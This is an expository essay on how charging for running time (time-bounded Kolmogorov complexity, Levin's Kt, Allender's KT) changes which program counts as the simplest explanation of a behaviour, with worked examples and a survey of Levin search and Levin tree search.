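# How Charging for Computation Changes Which Explanation of a Behavior Is Simplest

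## Programs as explanations, and why interpreters and lookup tables win

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The same idea yields a theory of explanation, in which a program explains an observed behavior by reproducing it, and a shorter program explains it better. Researchers have applied this standard to automatic program search, sequence prediction, inferring people's goals from their actions, the philosophy of mind and the study of neural networks. A known weakness of the standard is that it ignores how long a program runs, and some programs that score very well on length reveal nothing about how the behavior arises. Penalizing running time changes which explanation is simplest, though not always for the better.

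A sealed box has twenty switches and one lamp. Somebody tries every setting of the switches in counting order (all down, then only the last one up, and so on), writing 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it stays dark. The result is a string of 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits. What would it mean to explain this string?

One program that reproduces the record is a *lookup table*, which stores every answer and computes nothing. If the wiring lights the lamp whenever an odd number of switches are up, a program of a few lines can produce the same string by counting the raised switches and printing 1 if the count is odd. But one could write a lookup table for any box, and reading it teaches nothing about how this one works. The table is a *degenerate explanation*, one that reproduces the behavior and scores well on some measure (here, speed) without showing where the behavior comes from.

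Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, traces this worry to Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that for any finite set of points, some equation passes through all of them, so the mere existence of a law means little. In Chaitin's version, a theory is a program that calculates the facts, and there is always a program exactly as long as the facts that just prints them. On this view, a theory succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it explains.

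### Kolmogorov complexity

Comparing lengths requires a fixed language. The theory therefore fixes a *reference machine* U, a universal computer on which to count every program's bits, and defines the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x as the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the number of bits in the program p, and the formula does not include running time. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea separately in the 1960s, as Li and Vitányi recount in *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications* (1990).

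Two other wirings of the box are extreme cases. If the lamp follows the last switch and ignores the rest, the record is a million bits of alternating 0s and 1s. A program for it needs the pattern "01", an instruction to repeat, and a 20-bit count. If instead the manufacturer flipped a coin for each setting and wired the box accordingly, there is almost certainly no short program. Li and Vitányi prove this by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−g) programs shorter than n−g bits, so at most a fraction 2^−g of the strings can be shortened by more than g bits. With g = 20, that is fewer than one record in a million. K(x) also cannot exceed n by more than a small constant, since a program can always contain a copy of x. For the coin-flip box, the lookup table is about as short as any explanation gets, and it omits nothing, because there is no further fact about the wiring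 to state.

Appearance is a poor guide to which case applies. Fortnow's *Kolmogorov Complexity* compares three 24-bit strings. The first alternates, the second has no apparent pattern, and the third, 110100110010110100101100, looks about as disordered as the second. Yet the third string's bit at position i is 1 exactly when the binary form of i contains an odd number of ones, so the string matches the record of the odd-count box from the second entry on.

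### Why the constant matters

K depends on the reference machine, but only within limits. By the *invariance theorem*, for any other machine V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Suppose all the machines are numbered, and U reads its input as n zeros, then a one, then a program p, which it runs as machine number n would. Any program for that machine then works on U with n + 1 extra bits. This constant is the length of an *interpreter*, a general program that runs whatever program it is given. Interpreters make the theory objective, but they also cause the problem discussed below.

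Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, developed very small languages partly to measure such constants. In his notes for the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, an interpreter for one of these languages takes 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits. Written in the language itself, it takes 232 bits. A difference of a few thousand bits is negligible for a record of a million coin flips. But the alternating record may have a program of well under a hundred bits, so the difference between languages can be larger than the whole program.

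*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states that the complexities per bit on any two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, its complexities on them can differ by any amount. For example, a machine can be built to print the million-bit coin-flip record when its program starts with 1, and otherwise to behave like U on the remaining bits. This machine is still universal, and the record has a complexity of one bit on it.

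One way to handle this is to commit to one specific language, so that the error terms become actual integers, as *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* and related work do. More often, authors drop the constants and assume that the differences they care about are larger, as Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) openly do in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*. That is reasonable for long records, but much less so when two rival explanations differ by a few hundred bits, as they usually do with interpreters.

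### The same preference as a probability

Solomonoff's version replaces the single shortest program with a weighted sum over all of them. The *Solomonoff prior* is

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that produce x when no shorter beginning of the same program does, so that nothing is counted twice. If the reference machine is fed coin flips instead of a program, M(x) is the probability that its output starts with x. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate the sum and the lookup table for a regular record contributes almost nothing. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where M(x1) is the prior for x followed by a 1.

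Sterkenburg doubts the common view that this vindicates Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple hypotheses. The resulting predictions do converge to the truth on every computable sequence, but this is because the prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. One can write the same priors in forms where description length plays no visible part. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since convergence in the long run does not show that the shortest explanation of a given record is the informative one. Like K, the prior also takes no account of running time, so a program that takes a billion years to print the record has the same weight as an equally long one that takes a second.

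### Model and data

Suppose a loose contact now inverts the lamp on a random one percent of the settings. A sensible explanation combines the odd-count rule with a list of the settings where it fails. This is a *two-part code*, which consists of a model followed by data encoded with the model's help. Its length is the sum of the two parts' lengths. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of astronomical observations, where the model contains the law of gravity with its parameters and the data part contains the measurement errors. Elmoznino and colleagues compare the model to a software library and the data to code written with it.

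We can make rough estimates of the bits each alternative needs for the faulty box. The odd-count rule might take 200 bits, though that is only a guess. Listing a random one percent of settings as exceptions takes about 0.081 bits per setting, or 85,000 bits altogether. The table below uses Tromp's 232 bits for the interpreter and omits the small number of bits needed to mark where the model ends.

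| Split of the record | Model | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-count rule; then the exceptions | 200 | 85,000 | 85,200 |
| Lookup table; no data | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Rule and exceptions fused into one model; no data | 85,200 | 0 | 85,200 |
| Interpreter; then rule and exceptions as its input | 232 | 85,200 | 85,432 |

One degenerate extreme puts everything into the model. The crude version is a lookup table, which length rejects here by a factor of twelve. The compressed version is a single program that prints only this record. That program contains both the rule and every accident of the loose contact without separating them, yet its total length ties with that of the informative split.

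The opposite end puts everything into the data, so the model is an interpreter and its input is the shortest program for the record. Vitányi proves that a model of fixed size is enough for any record x, because if a model T turns data d into x, then the universal machine turns the pair (T, d) into x. An observer who studies that model learns how to run programs but learns nothing about switches or lamps.

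Total length barely distinguishes these descriptions. No split can be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant, and the interpreter's total is always within a constant of K(x). In the table, the interpreter is 232 bits longer than the informative split, a difference of less than a third of one percent on a total of 85,000 bits, and a different reference machine could reverse the order. Breaking ties by model size makes the problem worse. On many machines, preferring the smaller model selects the interpreter, while preferring the larger one selects the fused program. The rule with its list of exceptions lies between the two, and length gives no reason to choose it.

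Conditions that sound stricter do not exclude the interpreter either. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) defines a good model as one that is much simpler than the data and supports a description close to the shortest possible. A fair coin meets both conditions as a model of random tosses. If any program may serve as a model, an interpreter meets them for any data. Vitányi wants the size of the smallest adequate model (its "sophistication") to measure structure, so he admits only models that halt on every input, which excludes true interpreters because they run forever on some inputs.

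In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans get around the ban by giving the interpreter a step limit that grows as fast as the Ackermann function, so fast that no ordinary program ever reaches it. This interpreter halts on every input and behaves like the original on any string one is likely to meet. For some reference machines, it is the best model for all such strings. For others, the models that encode the entire record beat every alternative by arbitrarily many bits. Bloem and colleagues also describe a universal machine that names other machines by very long runs of zeros. Using a fairly simple machine directly would then take more storage than the observable universe holds, so the shortest programs go through a more efficient universal machine instead, and the interpreter gives the shortest total length.

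Neural networks can also consist of an interpreter and a program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for a proof about compression. Its attention and other processing weights act as the interpreter, and learnable "prompt tokens" in front of the input contain the program. The interpreting weights implement a general-purpose computer, so explaining what the network does also requires looking at the program in the prompt tokens.

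### Finding, running and checking

A short explanation may still be useless to the *observer*, the person or system that has to do something with it. The observer's task varies, and an explanation that takes little computation to use for one task may take a lot for another.

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every record. One can run every program shorter than a record x, advancing each one step in turn, and every program that prints x will eventually do so. But some programs never halt, as Li and Vitányi point out, and no general method determines which, so a shorter program that is still running might yet print x. By Chaitin's theorem, proving that a particular N-bit program is the shortest for its output also takes a theory of about N bits. In practice, search fails well before it reaches these limits. Shaw and colleagues built by hand a compact transformer that solves an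 algorithmic task, and their description-length measure favored it, but standard training from a random start did not find solutions of this kind.

A program's running time is separate from its length. Fortnow notes that the shortest program for a string can run very slowly, and often must. If some computable limit covered the running times of all shortest programs, a program could run every short program up to that limit, see which strings none of them had printed, and so list infinitely many incompressible strings, which is impossible.

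Checking the explanation of the twenty-switch box takes one run and a comparison with the record. With 300 switches there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe, so the observer can only check a sample. Vitányi remarks that if a function has infinitely many inputs, one can never verify agreement on all of them. Sometimes, though, checking takes less computation than producing the behavior. Fortnow contrasts programs that print x with programs that recognize it, answering yes to x and no to every other string. Given unlimited time, anybody can turn a recognizer into a printer by trying all strings in order. Doing this quickly in general would require a fast method for solving any logical formula that has exactly one solution, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. Under a measure that counts only the time spent checking, an explanation can therefore score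 well even if nobody could recover the behavior from it in a reasonable time.

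## One behavior, four explanations: what each time charge selects

An invented example lets us compare the ways of charging for time exactly. Suppose a device answers each 20-bit question with one bit, so its complete record is again 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits long. Suppose also that four programs reproduce this record, each answering one question at a time.

Program A is a lookup table. It holds the whole record plus 200 bits of code that finds the right entry, and it takes 20 steps, one for each bit of the question. Program B computes the answer by the same rule as the device. It has 600 bits and takes 1,024 steps. Program C contains a test that only the right rule passes, instead of the rule itself. For every question, it generates candidate rules until one passes, then applies that one. C has only 300 bits but takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion. Program D states B's rule in a more convenient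 language and runs it through an interpreter. The interpreter and the restated rule together have 550 bits, and each step of B becomes a hundred steps, or 102,400 in all.

B is the best explanation for someone who wants to know how the device works. A contains no rule, and C states a condition that the rule meets but not the rule itself. D contains the rule, but in the interpreter's input, so a reader has to learn a second language to find it.

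| Program | Length in bits | Steps per answer | Length + log2(steps) | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lookup table | 1,048,776 | 20 | 1,048,780.3 | 1,048,796 |
| B, direct rule | 600 | 1,024 | 610 | 1,624 |
| C, brute-force search | 300 | 2^40 | 340 | about 1.1 trillion |
| D, interpreted rule | 550 | 102,400 | 566.6 | 102,950 |

The true measures are minima over all programs, but this comparison includes only four. C is the shortest of them, so it is the simplest by Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, C needs 18 minutes for one answer and more than 36 years for the whole record, while B needs about a microsecond and about a second, respectively.

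### A fixed limit

Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of his 1965 paper, concedes that his theory ignores "difficulty", and that some objects have very short programs that may take unrealistically long to produce them. He announced a study of how the necessary program length, K^t(x), depends on the permissible difficulty t, but it never appeared. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, suggest two possible reasons. There is no "right" machine for counting steps, and many questions about K^t quickly lead to the unsolved P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

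The *time-limited complexity* that grew out of this remark is

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) outputs x within t steps }

The step count can cover the whole string or any single bit of it. *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) uses a per-bit count, and so does the example. If the limit applied to the whole record, no program could meet one below a million steps, because writing out a million bits takes at least that many.

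For a given record, K^t is a function of t that falls as the limit rises. For the device it has four levels.

| Limit on steps per answer | Shortest program that meets it | K^t |
|---|---|---|
| below 20 | none | infinite |
| 20 to 1,023 | A | 1,048,776 |
| 1,024 to 102,399 | B | 600 |
| 102,400 to 2^40 − 1 | D | 550 |
| 2^40 or more | C | 300 |

A limit of 100 steps therefore leaves only the lookup table, a limit of 4,096 selects B, and a limit of 2^20 selects D. Although 2^20 is far below the trillion steps C takes, it is high enough to allow D, the slower interpreted version, which is selected over B because it is 50 bits shorter and time within the limit isn't counted. A limit of 1,000 steps is 24 too few for B, so the complexity jumps from 600 bits to over a million. The definition doesn't help find the range of limits that selects the informative program.

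An observer with this kind of patience considers all waits shorter than a deadline equally good and any answer that arrives later worthless. This describes a controller that must react within a millisecond fairly well, but it describes a scientist poorly, since a scientist would often wait another minute for a shorter theory.

The time limit usually depends on the length of the output. Fortnow's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* explains why with a program that prints n zeros. The program needs only about log n bits, so its running time is exponential in its own length, even though no program could print the zeros faster.

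Semenov and colleagues show that for any computable time limit t(n) and every n, there is a string of n bits whose K^t is at least n but whose K is only of the order of log n. One such string is the first, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than n bits prints within the limit. Its K is small because a short program can find it by running every program shorter than n bits up to the limit. No program that prints the string within the limit is shorter than one that stores about n bits, as a lookup table does. If the limit is removed, a brute-force search like C is the shortest.

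Leonard Adleman described a more natural case in 1979. The number 2^136 + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute from it, while a random number of the same size has no short description. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1" is also a short description of a number, but computing that number means factoring a 41-digit number, which was hard in 1979 and takes a laptop seconds today. If we only allowed descriptions that a computer of the day could run in an afternoon, this one would have been ruled out in 1979 but allowed now, so the simplest explanation of the factor would have changed.

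### The logarithm of time

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, removed the need for a separate limit by including the running time in the score. According to Allender, he developed the idea in the early 1970s. The definition stands in a short passage of Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, and in today's notation *Levin complexity* is

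Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2 t : U(p) outputs x in t steps }

C still wins under Kt. Its trillion steps add only 40 bits, for a score of 340 against 566.6 for D and 610 for B. C would lose to D above about 2^267 steps per answer and to B above 2^310. Both running times are impractical, and the second is over 10^76 years at a billion steps per second. In general, a program that is k bits shorter can be up to 2^k times slower without losing.

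Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time to a program's length because it measures the work of finding the program as well as running it. The lecture slides *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC* define the "age" of a string as the smallest value of 2^|p| · t over the programs p that print it in t steps. Somebody who writes programs by flipping coins needs about 2^|p| attempts to hit on p, and running it takes t steps. Kt is the logarithm of that product, and Levin built a search procedure on this idea. For an observer who has to discover the explanation by blind trial, 2^40 steps are negligible beside the 2^300 attempts it takes to find C. Finding B would take 2^600 attempts, so such an observer is right to prefer C.

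An observer who already has all four programs doesn't need to search for them, so only the running time matters. Kt still counts the attempts needed to find each program, and they add so much to the total that they hide the running time.

The time term does matter when running time grows exponentially with the length of the data. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of finding an n-bit prime. The fastest method they know of that uses no randomness takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and a program for it needs only about log n bits, so some n-bit prime has a Kt of at most about n/2. For n = 1,000, that bound is about 500 bits, nearly all of it from the time term. By contrast, the device's record is a million bits long, and a search of 2^40 steps adds only 40 bits to Kt, too few to matter.

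Charging for time also makes the score computable. Some program always prints the record directly, so a search can abandon any other program once its length plus the logarithm of its running time exceeds the direct program's score. Oliveira notes in *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity* that this takes time exponential in the length of the string, whereas no algorithm computes K at all. A fast method for computing Kt seems unlikely, but proving that none exists is a long-standing open problem, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026).

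### Time itself

The third measure drops the logarithm. Allender (2001), in *When Worlds Collide*, introduced *KT complexity*, with a capital T because time weighs more heavily:

KT(x) = min { |p| + t : for every i, U(p, i) outputs bit i of x within t steps }

The program receives a position i and returns the bit at that position, just as the device receives a question and returns an answer. If the program had to print all of x, t would be at least the length of x, so no record could score lower than its own length.

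KT selects B, with a score of 1,624. D follows at 102,950, then the lookup table at just over a million, and C comes last by a wide margin. Each extra step now adds as much to the score as an extra bit. D is 50 bits shorter than B, which would offset 50 extra steps, but it takes 101,376 more steps than B.

The lookup table also puts an upper limit on KT(x). Allender and colleagues show that KT(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a constant times the logarithm of that length. On this record, a program that needs two million steps per answer therefore scores worse than the table, however short the program is. KT selects the device's own rule in this example partly because that rule takes only 1,024 steps; at two million, it would select the table instead. Many real rules are that slow, such as those that simulate a physical process in small increments, and for these KT favors storing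 a million answers over waiting two milliseconds for one.

Theorists value KT for its connection to the size of hardware circuits. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into an output bit. Allender and colleagues prove that, for any record, KT is polynomially related to the size of the smallest circuit that answers all the questions, so neither can be small when the other is enormous. Goldberg and colleagues describe such a circuit as a compressed version of the record with a "local decoder", because it recovers any single entry without unpacking the rest.

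### The price of an interpreter

D and B state the same rule, so their scores differ only by the net effect of the interpreter. Under Kt, a hundredfold slowdown adds log2(100) = 6.6 bits, but the more convenient language saves 50, so D is ahead by 43.4. D would still be ahead if the interpreter slowed the rule down by a factor of a trillion, which would add 40 bits. Because Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, the penalty for using an interpreter comes almost entirely from the length of its code.

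The same calculation determines how much the choice of reference machine matters, because an interpreter translates between machines. Changing the machine adds a fixed number of bits under K, and measures that include time must also account for the interpreter's slowdown. Allender and colleagues use a universal machine that runs any other machine's programs with a constant number of extra bits and turns t steps into at most c · t · log t, where c depends on the other machine. They conclude that changing the machine shifts Kt by a logarithmic term and multiplies KT by a constant and a logarithm. The same change can alter K^t by a huge amount.

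For B, with c set to 1, the slowdown turns 1,024 steps into 10,240. Its Kt score rises by 3.3 bits and its KT score rises from 1,624 to 10,840. Under a limit of 4,096 steps, B no longer qualifies and the lookup table replaces it, so K^t rises from 600 to more than a million. Raising the limit to match the slowdown fixes this. Lu and Oliveira show that the complexity on the universal machine with limit c · t · log t is at most a constant above the complexity on the original machine with limit t. However, this fix requires knowing which machine the original limit was meant for.

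Levin avoided even the logarithmic term by using a storage modification machine, a model whose memory is a network of cells that the program can rewire. These machines can simulate one another with only a constant-factor slowdown, so switching between them changes Kt by at most a constant.

Kt barely depends on running time, so it barely changes with the choice of machine and doesn't rule out C and D. A charge heavy enough to rule out slow programs will also be sensitive to how the computer is built.

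### What to fix before counting

Even for very simple tasks, the number of steps depends on the computer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 12* compares Turing machines, basic models of computers that read and write symbols on tapes, on the task of checking that a string is some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A machine with two tapes copies the a's onto the second tape and matches them against the b's, which takes a number of steps proportional to the length N. A machine with one tape takes about N log N steps, where log N is about 20 for a million symbols. It sweeps back and forth, crossing out every other a and every other b and comparing whether the remaining numbers are odd or even, until nothing is left.

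The gap can be wider on other tasks, but it is bounded by the "square law" in Hartmanis and Stearns's *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, under which a single-tape machine can do in about T^2 steps what a machine with several tapes does in T. Squaring every running time in the example leaves the order under Kt unchanged, with C at 380, D at 583.3 and B at 620. Under KT, the scores of the table (A) and the informative program (B) both rise to 1,049,176. Before the squaring, the table's score was more than 600 times the program's.

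Program A's count of 20 steps also depends on how the machine reads memory. It assumes *random access*, meaning that the machine writes down an address and receives the entry at once. Allender and colleagues give their machines this ability for the input. A machine that has to move along a tape would pass up to a million cells before reaching the entry. Real hardware lies between the two. According to the course notes *Week 11*, access time grows roughly with the square root of the memory's size when the memory is laid out in two dimensions, and with the cube root in three. If the constants are 1, reading a table of 2^20 entries takes 1,024 steps in two dimensions, the same as B, and about 102 in three. In either layout, no program in the example would meet the limit of 100.

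A time charge can be based on worst-case or average time. KT as defined above requires every bit within t steps, so one hard question determines the score. A program might answer all but one of the questions in 100 steps each and take 2^30 steps for the last. Its worst case is about a billion steps, and its average is 1,124, close to B's. Whether this program is fast depends on how often the hard question comes up, so calculating an average requires a probability for each question, which the record doesn't contain.

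Charging for total time instead of time per question can also change which explanation is simplest. If the score is length plus the time for all the questions somebody actually asks, A scores 1,048,776 + 20N for N questions and B scores 600 + 1,024N. They tie at N = 1,044, about a tenth of one percent of the possible questions, and beyond that A, the table, has the lower score. An observer who intends to use the device heavily therefore has good reason to store the answers, even though the table explains nothing. Under Kt, summing over all the questions multiplies every running time by 2^20, which adds 20 bits to each score, so C still has the lowest.

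Totals also depend on what the observer may keep between questions. C repeats its search for every answer, but an observer who saves the rule after the first search can produce the whole record in about 18 minutes instead of 36 years. From then on, the observer has something very like B.

Time can also be measured by something other than steps. In a circuit, one can count the gates (the *size*) or measure the longest path from input to output (the *depth*). Depth corresponds to time if all the gates on one level work at once. The odd-count rule for the twenty switches takes 19 gates that each compare two bits, with a depth of 19 if they form a chain and 5 if they form a tree. A lookup table for any 20-bit question is a tree of about a million selectors, 20 levels deep. Charging for size rules the table out, but charging for depth alone makes it nearly equal to the chain, because depth doesn't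 measure how much the circuit stores.

The last choice is the exchange rate between bits and steps. KT sets it at one bit per step, mostly for convenience. With other rates, each of the four programs can win:

| Value of one bit | Winner under length plus time |
|---|---|
| less than about 1/1,044 of a step | A |
| from there up to about 2,028 steps | B |
| about 2,028 to 4.4 billion steps | D |
| more than about 4.4 billion steps | C |

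The boundary between A and B is again 1,044, since asking N questions has the same effect as charging N bits per step. The logarithmic charge can be adjusted too. At one bit per doubling of the running time, it selects C, and B needs more than ten bits per doubling to win. D does not win at any logarithmic rate.

On the computer with a billion steps per second, D replaces B when an observer would wait two microseconds longer per answer for each bit saved in the explanation. C, the brute-force search, replaces D when the observer would wait 4.4 seconds per bit. An observer who would wait five seconds per bit should therefore choose C.

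## Finding a program when time is part of its cost: Levin search

Levin search looks for a program that solves a given problem when the program's length and running time are unknown. It works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number or reproducing a record. According to *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory*, by Allender, Koucký and colleagues, Levin devised Kt to help prove that this search is optimal, and published the definition more than a decade after the optimality theorem.

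The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps and checks its output. In phase 3, for example, the two 1-bit programs get four steps each, the four 2-bit programs get two, and the eight 3-bit programs get one. Phase 4 restarts all of these with twice as many steps and adds the sixteen 4-bit programs.

A program that prints a solution in t steps succeeds as soon as 2^(i−|p|) is at least t, which means that

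i ≥ |p| + log2 t

The right-hand side is the score that Kt minimizes, so the search finds programs in order of Kt, up to rounding. An extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so it adds as much work as doubling the running time. This is why Kt uses the logarithm of time.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 2^12 = 4,096 steps. In phase 31 it gets 2^11 steps, half of what it needs, and in phase 32 it succeeds. Phase i takes at most i × 2^i steps, because there are 2^l programs of each length l from 1 to i, and each gets 2^(i−l) steps. Phases 1 to 32 therefore take at most 31 × 2^33 + 2 steps, or about 2.7 × 10^11. At a billion steps per second, the search takes at most about four and a half minutes, and the program it finds runs in about four microseconds.

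Encoding programs so that none is the beginning of another saves most of this time. The values 2^−|p| then add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps and all 32 phases take less than nine seconds. Marking where each program ends may add a few bits. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the general form, in which each program p gets a share P(p) of a time budget T, and T doubles after every unsuccessful round. P can be any probability distribution over programs, and P(p) = 2^−|p| with T = 2^i gives the schedule above.

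### Optimal up to a constant

With this encoding, the search takes at most about 4 × 2^|p| × t steps, where t includes the time for checking the answer. One factor of two comes from rounding up to a whole phase, and the other comes from running the earlier phases. The factor 2^|p| doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so if the fastest possible factoring program takes t(n) steps for an n-digit number, Levin search factors such numbers in a constant times t(n) steps, even if nobody has discovered that program.

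For a 20-bit program, which is shorter than three characters of ordinary text (24 bits), the constant is about four million. For B, the 600-bit rule of the device with 20-bit questions, it is over 10^181. Schmidhuber says this kind of optimality may count as an academic exercise that shows how irrelevant a statement about growth rates can be in practice.

Levin search is itself a short program that solves the problem, but it is a degenerate explanation of the solution. Like C, the brute-force program for the same device, it contains a test for the right rule but not the rule itself. A charge for the actual number of steps can rule it out, but a charge based only on how running time grows with problem size can't, because Levin search's running time grows at the same rate as the best program's.

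Marcus Hutter presented an algorithm as the fastest and shortest for all well-defined problems. As Schmidhuber describes it, the algorithm spends part of its time searching through proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within some time limit, and concentrates on those with the best limits found so far. It therefore doesn't need solutions that are easy to check. Its running time is at most 1 + ε times that of the best such program, where ε can be as small as one likes, plus a fixed amount for the proof search.

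That fixed amount may be enormous. If the shortest useful proof had 1,000 bits, trying all proofs up to that length would take on the order of 2^1000 steps. The theorem still poses a problem for anyone who hopes that penalizing running time will select informative programs, because Hutter's algorithm contains nothing about the problem except its definition, yet on large enough inputs it is almost as fast as the best program and may be much shorter.

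### Reusing earlier solutions

Neither algorithm learns from previous searches. One remedy is to raise the probability of code that has worked before. Suppose an earlier search found a useful 300-bit routine, and the language now includes a 10-bit name for it. Any program that calls the routine becomes 290 bits shorter, and the work of finding it falls by a factor of 2^290. Adding the name changes the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, such a change alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can determine whether a search ever finds the program.

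Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) solves a sequence of tasks and permanently stores each successful program. Later programs can call a stored program, copy it or edit the copy. They can also change how likely the search is to try each further instruction. For every new task, OOPS divides its time equally between two searches. One tries programs of every kind on all the tasks so far, while the other tries only extensions of the latest successful program, and only on the new task. If that program already contains a general solution, OOPS spends at most half of the remaining time looking for alternatives.

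In Schmidhuber's experiment, OOPS first learned to print k ones followed by k twos, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The program solved every case up to 30 disks and would also work for more. The 30-disk case takes 2^30 − 1 moves, or about a billion. The program reused parts of the earlier solution, so the choice and order of the tasks contributed to the result. The initial language also helped, since it already had instructions for recursion and for moves in the puzzle.

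### A learned policy instead of program length

Levin tree search replaces program length with the predictions of a trained model. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, apply it to puzzles in which a player must find a sequence of moves that reaches a goal. Each node of the search tree is a sequence of moves. A *policy*, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to every possible next move, and the probability π(n) of a node n is the product of the probabilities along its path. The search always expands the node with the lowest value of

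d(n) / π(n)

where d(n) is the node's depth, counting the root as 1. The logarithm of this cost is log2(1/π(n)) + log2 d(n), which has the same form as Kt. The length of a program becomes the number of bits needed to specify the moves in a code fitted to the policy, and depth stands in for running time.

The search expands at most c nodes before it reaches a goal, where c is the lowest d/π of any goal node. When it reaches the goal, every end point n of the tree explored so far has a d(n)/π(n) of at most c, so its depth d(n) is at most c × π(n). The path to each end point contains d(n) nodes, and the probabilities of all the end points add up to at most 1, so the tree has at most c nodes.

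Without the charge for depth, the search may never reach its goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a tree whose left branch is an endless chain without further choices, so every node on it has probability 1/2. The right branch keeps splitting in two, and the goal is there, two moves from the root, with probability 1/4. A search that always expands the most probable node follows the chain forever. With the charge, the search expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. Counting the root as depth 1, this ratio is 3 ÷ 1/4 = 12 for the goal and 4, 6, 8 and so on for the chain's nodes, so the search expands at most five of them before it reaches the goal.

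The bound depends only on the best single path. If half of the paths of length d lead to a goal but each has a tiny probability, Levin tree search expands at least 2^d nodes, whereas sampling paths at random succeeds after a few attempts. Kt has the same limitation, because it takes the minimum over programs instead of summing their probabilities as Solomonoff's prior does.

Orseau and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Without search, a single run of the network's policy on each level solved 669 of them. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000 in 6.6 million expansions. LAMA, an established planning program that uses no policy, also solved them all, in 3.2 million. Two levels account for Levin tree search's higher total. On the other 998, it needed 2.7 million expansions and LAMA needed 3.1 million.

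If the policy assigns a necessary move a probability of one in a million, that move multiplies the bound by a million. Orseau and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture of 99 percent network and 1 percent random choice among the four moves. This limits the factor for any one move to 400, and it reduced the total to 5.0 million expansions.

Better search cannot make up for a poor policy under this cost function. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a lower bound on the number of expansions. For a binary tree and a uniform policy, this bound is close to the size of the whole tree. Later versions therefore add other information. In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025) train a network to propose intermediate goals, using data from both failed and successful searches.

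Another approach is to restart the search at promising points. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, describe a binary tree of depth 100 with a single solution at the bottom and 1,000 recognizable clues halfway down, one of which is on the path to the solution. Levin tree search must visit at least 2^99 nodes in the worst case. Finding all the clues and searching below each one takes about 1,001 × 2^51 visits, fewer by a factor of almost 300 billion. Their algorithm implicitly starts a search at every node and divides its effort among these searches according to each node's weight. If ordinary Levin tree search takes time T, the new algorithm with q restarting points takes time proportional to q times the q-th root of T in the best case.

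In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) compute these weights automatically. Their hybrid version combines clusters of closely connected positions with a learned estimate of the distance to the goal. The table gives the average number of expansions on test puzzles. Weighted A* uses estimated distance but no policy.

| Puzzle | Levin tree search | Learned subgoals | Hybrid restarts | Weighted A* |
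|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collecting diamonds) | 195,451 | 360 | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (making tools) | 306,224 | 1,413 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,631 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Traveling salesman on a grid | 217 | 46 | 56 | 180,381 |

Every method solved all the test puzzles, except that plain Levin tree search solved only 10 of 100 on BoulderDash. Some of the largest gaps between methods are due more to training than to search, since each method had to learn from the puzzles it solved, and those that ran out of training time were left with nearly useless networks. The hybrid's main advantage is coping with clutter. When irrelevant dirt filled 30 percent of the BoulderDash grid, the hybrid solved all 10,000 training puzzles in 16.5 hours, while the subgoal method solved 11 in 278 hours.

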